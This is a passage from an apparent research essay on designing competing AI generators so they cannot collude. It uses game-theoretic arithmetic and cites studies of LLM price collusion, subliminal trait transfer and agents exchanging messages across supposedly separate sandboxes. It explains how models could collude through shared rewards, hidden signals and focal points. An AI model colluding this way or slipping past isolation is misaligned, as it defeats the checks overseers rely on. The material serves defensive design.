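Separate developers help protect against collusion only if they use different base models, so two companies that fine-tune the same open model don't provide this protection. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) examined two versions of one OLMo model, one tuned to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. Internal patterns linked to a trait in either version helped predict the number sequences that the other wrote under that trait's influence. Patterns from a different model family did not help.

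### Several generators competing for a prize

With more than one generator, the builder can reward whichever finds the strongest rival. Suppose three generators in the parabola game each submit a line without seeing the others' lines. The generator with the strongest line wins a prize of 1, and generators that tie split it.

If all three offer y = 0, which allows a score of 1, each earns 1/3. A generator that switches to y = 0.01 allows a score of only 0.98 and takes the whole prize. Another can then beat it with y = 0.02, and so on until one of them offers y = 1/2, which no line can beat.

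The system should credit the designer with its lowest score against any submitted rival. Even weak rivals are then useful if their weaknesses differ. An experiment can score 1 against either y = 0 or y = 1 alone, but no experiment can guarantee more than 1/2 when both are submitted. Three generators that all submit y = 0 are no more useful than one.

A shared bonus can stop the undercutting. Suppose the system also gives each generator a bonus b when the designer's score reaches 1/2. If all three generators offer y = 0.29, the line that allows exactly this score, each earns 1/3 + b. A generator that switches to a stronger line earns 1, but then no generator gets the bonus. In a single round, switching therefore increases a generator's reward only if b is less than 2/3.

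Repetition makes the agreement much easier to keep. Suppose each generator weights each round 0.9 times as much as the one before, and if one switches, all three offer y = 1/2 from then on. Keeping to the agreement is worth 10 × (1/3 + b) in total, and switching is worth 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4, so the agreement holds once b exceeds about 0.07. A builder who relies on competition should make the prize many times larger than any bonus the generators could share.

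### Evidence from pricing games

Sellers face a similar choice, because each can gain customers by undercutting the others but all earn more if nobody does. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek into simulated markets with four sellers and no communication. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three charged the monopoly price would raise its profit for that round from 0.20 to 0.34. Prices still stayed high in many markets. On a scale from 0% for competitive profit to 100% for monopoly profit, markets of four Claude sellers reached 79%, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT sellers gained nothing over competitive profit, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

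Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model ones. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than their members' single-model markets, because Gemini opened with high prices and settled on high ones. Only the market with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee also describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

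The number of sellers had a clearer effect in Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, where all the sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. When a large version of the model was paired with a smaller one, prices were still 21% above the competitive level, because the large one led and the smaller one followed.

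Sellers in these games always profit from high prices, so the games resemble competition among generators only when the generators also have a bonus to share. In that case, the results suggest that three generators may be too few to prevent collusion. They also suggest that a builder should test particular combinations of models instead of assuming that models from different developers will compete.

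A model's developer is a poor predictor of how competitive the model is. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), the average cooperation rate was 55% for six Anthropic models and 28% for eight OpenAI models. But the OpenAI models ranged from 1.5% to 54%, a wider spread than the gap between the two companies' averages.

### When all the generators fail together

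One honest generator is enough if it finds a strong rival and the system uses the strongest one submitted. The arrangement then fails only when every generator colludes. Suppose each of three generators colludes with probability 0.2. If they do so independently, the probability that all three collude is

0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose half of that 0.2 comes from a common cause, such as a bonus available to all of them or a base model they share. With probability 0.1 the cause is present and all three collude. Otherwise each colludes independently with probability 1/9, which keeps its overall rate at 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The probability that all three collude is now

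0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10%

The common cause makes complete failure nearly thirteen times as likely, although each generator is as honest as before. Adding generators hardly helps.

| Number of generators | All collude, if independent | All collude, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Halving the common-cause rate to 0.05 while keeping each generator's overall rate at 0.2 would cut the figure for three generators to about 5.4%. A builder with three generators should therefore spend money on making them less alike before buying a fourth.

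The same arithmetic applies to honest generators that overlook the same rival hypothesis. Kim and colleagues measured a similar effect in a hiring simulation, in which each firm ranked applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If twenty firms ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so shared errors don't explain the whole difference.

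Copies of the same model make especially poor competing generators. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model tended to choose the same action. This helped them in games that rewarded matching, but they often made the same choice even in games that rewarded choosing differently.

### How a pooled prize restores the shared reward

Competition works because the winner gains at the losers' expense. If the three generators divide the prize equally whoever wins, each earns 1/3 whatever line it offers, so a generator gains nothing by undercutting the others. Any bonus for a decisive result then makes y = 0.29 the better offer for all three.

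A builder might try to fix this by making the pool larger when the designer scores less, for example by setting it to 1 − D and dividing it equally. Each generator then earns 1/4 if the strongest rival is y = 1/2 and 1/6 if it is y = 0.29, a difference of only 1/12. Any bonus above 1/12 therefore makes the weak rival more profitable, whereas a single generator that bears the whole loss would need a bonus above 1/4. The incentive to find a strong rival shrinks as more generators share the pool.

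Generators with a common owner can end up sharing a prize even if nobody intended it. If one developer supplies all three generators and trains them on their combined earnings, it doesn't matter which of them wins. And if the builder awards the prize pool only when the project succeeds, the generators and the designer share a reward that they can all gain through easy victories.

### What isolation blocks and what it costs

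Isolation limits the information each model has about the others. The simplest version starts a fresh instance of every model for each round, so a generator has no record of an earlier exchange of favours or a code that worked last time. In Cahyono's reviewing game, wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion, though the reward had also stopped by then.

Fresh instances of a model keep any habit trained into its weights, and retraining may not remove the habit if the new training data come from the old model. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each generation was a fresh copy of one base model, trained only on number sequences written by the previous generation. A preference for owls was still detectable after ten generations.

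Each new instance of the generator lacks information about why earlier rivals failed, which is a scientific drawback. A critic who has seen three explanations of a drug's effect fail has a better idea of where to look for a fourth. The admissibility check will reject the three old explanations, but it doesn't provide that insight. The builder can give each new instance a list of refuted rivals in a fixed format, which restores some of the knowledge but also creates a narrow channel for signals.

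Secret commitment stops an honest designer from tailoring the experiment to the rival, which can greatly increase the number of measurements needed. In the parabola game, suppose theory has ruled out every line except y = 0, but the designer doesn't know this. The balanced experiment scores 1/2 against that line, while an experiment at the two ends would have scored 1. With constant, normally distributed measurement noise, halving the score doubles the number of measurements needed for the same statistical power. The system could reduce this inefficiency by revealing the rival after the scored round and letting the designer run a tailored follow-up that earns no reward.

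Isolating the generators should also weaken agreements among them, since a generator can't punish another for breaking an agreement if it doesn't see this happen. When Keppo and colleagues gave one of two sellers less access to its competitor's past prices, the price increase fell from 22% to 7%. But isolated generators will sometimes duplicate each other's work, and they can't develop each other's half-formed ideas into strong rival hypotheses.

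Logging every message gives investigators a record to test and removes private channels. *Colosseum* contains exploratory evidence that some smaller models collude without being prompted to when a secret channel is opened between two agents. But message logs can't reveal an agreement that needs no messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of sales agents that each work out that price cuts provoke retaliation. Their messages would contain nothing suspicious, but their written reasoning might show the logic. The builder should therefore also record the models' reasoning, if their developers make it available.

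Logged channels also have drawbacks, particularly if the builder restricts them to fixed templates. A designer that misreads a rival's prediction has no easy way to get it clarified. In human adversarial collaboration, opponents can settle such misunderstandings before anyone runs the experiment. Scientists may also hesitate to put unpublished ideas into a record that several companies can read.

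Builders need to check that isolation works. METR and Redwood Research found that agents in supposedly separate sandboxes had exchanged messages through an unsanctioned channel (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Each design against the three routes

The table shows how these designs and the strictly zero-sum reward affect each of the three routes to collusion. Only the zero-sum reward weakens the incentive behind all three, and only if it covers all of the models' goals.

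| Design | Shared reward | Hidden signal | Focal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly zero-sum reward | Removes it, unless a bonus remains outside the contest | Leaves the generator no reason to signal | Leaves the generator no reason to offer an obvious weak rival |
| Separate developers | Removes a common owner's reward, but not a bonus from the buyer | Removes codes that depend on shared weights or joint training, but not public tricks | Helps only where the models' habits differ |
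| Competing generators, prize to the winner | Works if the prize far outweighs the bonus | One honest generator can make the signal useless | Fails if all of them think of the same weak rival |
| Competing generators, pooled prize | Creates or strengthens it | One honest generator still helps, but has little reason to make the effort | Fails if all of them think of the same weak rival |
| Fresh instances without shared memory | Leaves the bonus, but stops exchanges of favours between rounds | Removes codes learned in earlier rounds, but not those in the weights | No effect |
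| Secret commitment | Little effect, since a weak rival can still earn the bonus | Blocks signals in the rival itself, but not in text the designer sees earlier | Stops the designer from simply responding to the rival, so obvious choices matter more |
| Logged channels | No effect | Provides a record to test, and templates leave less room for a code | No effect, because no message passes |
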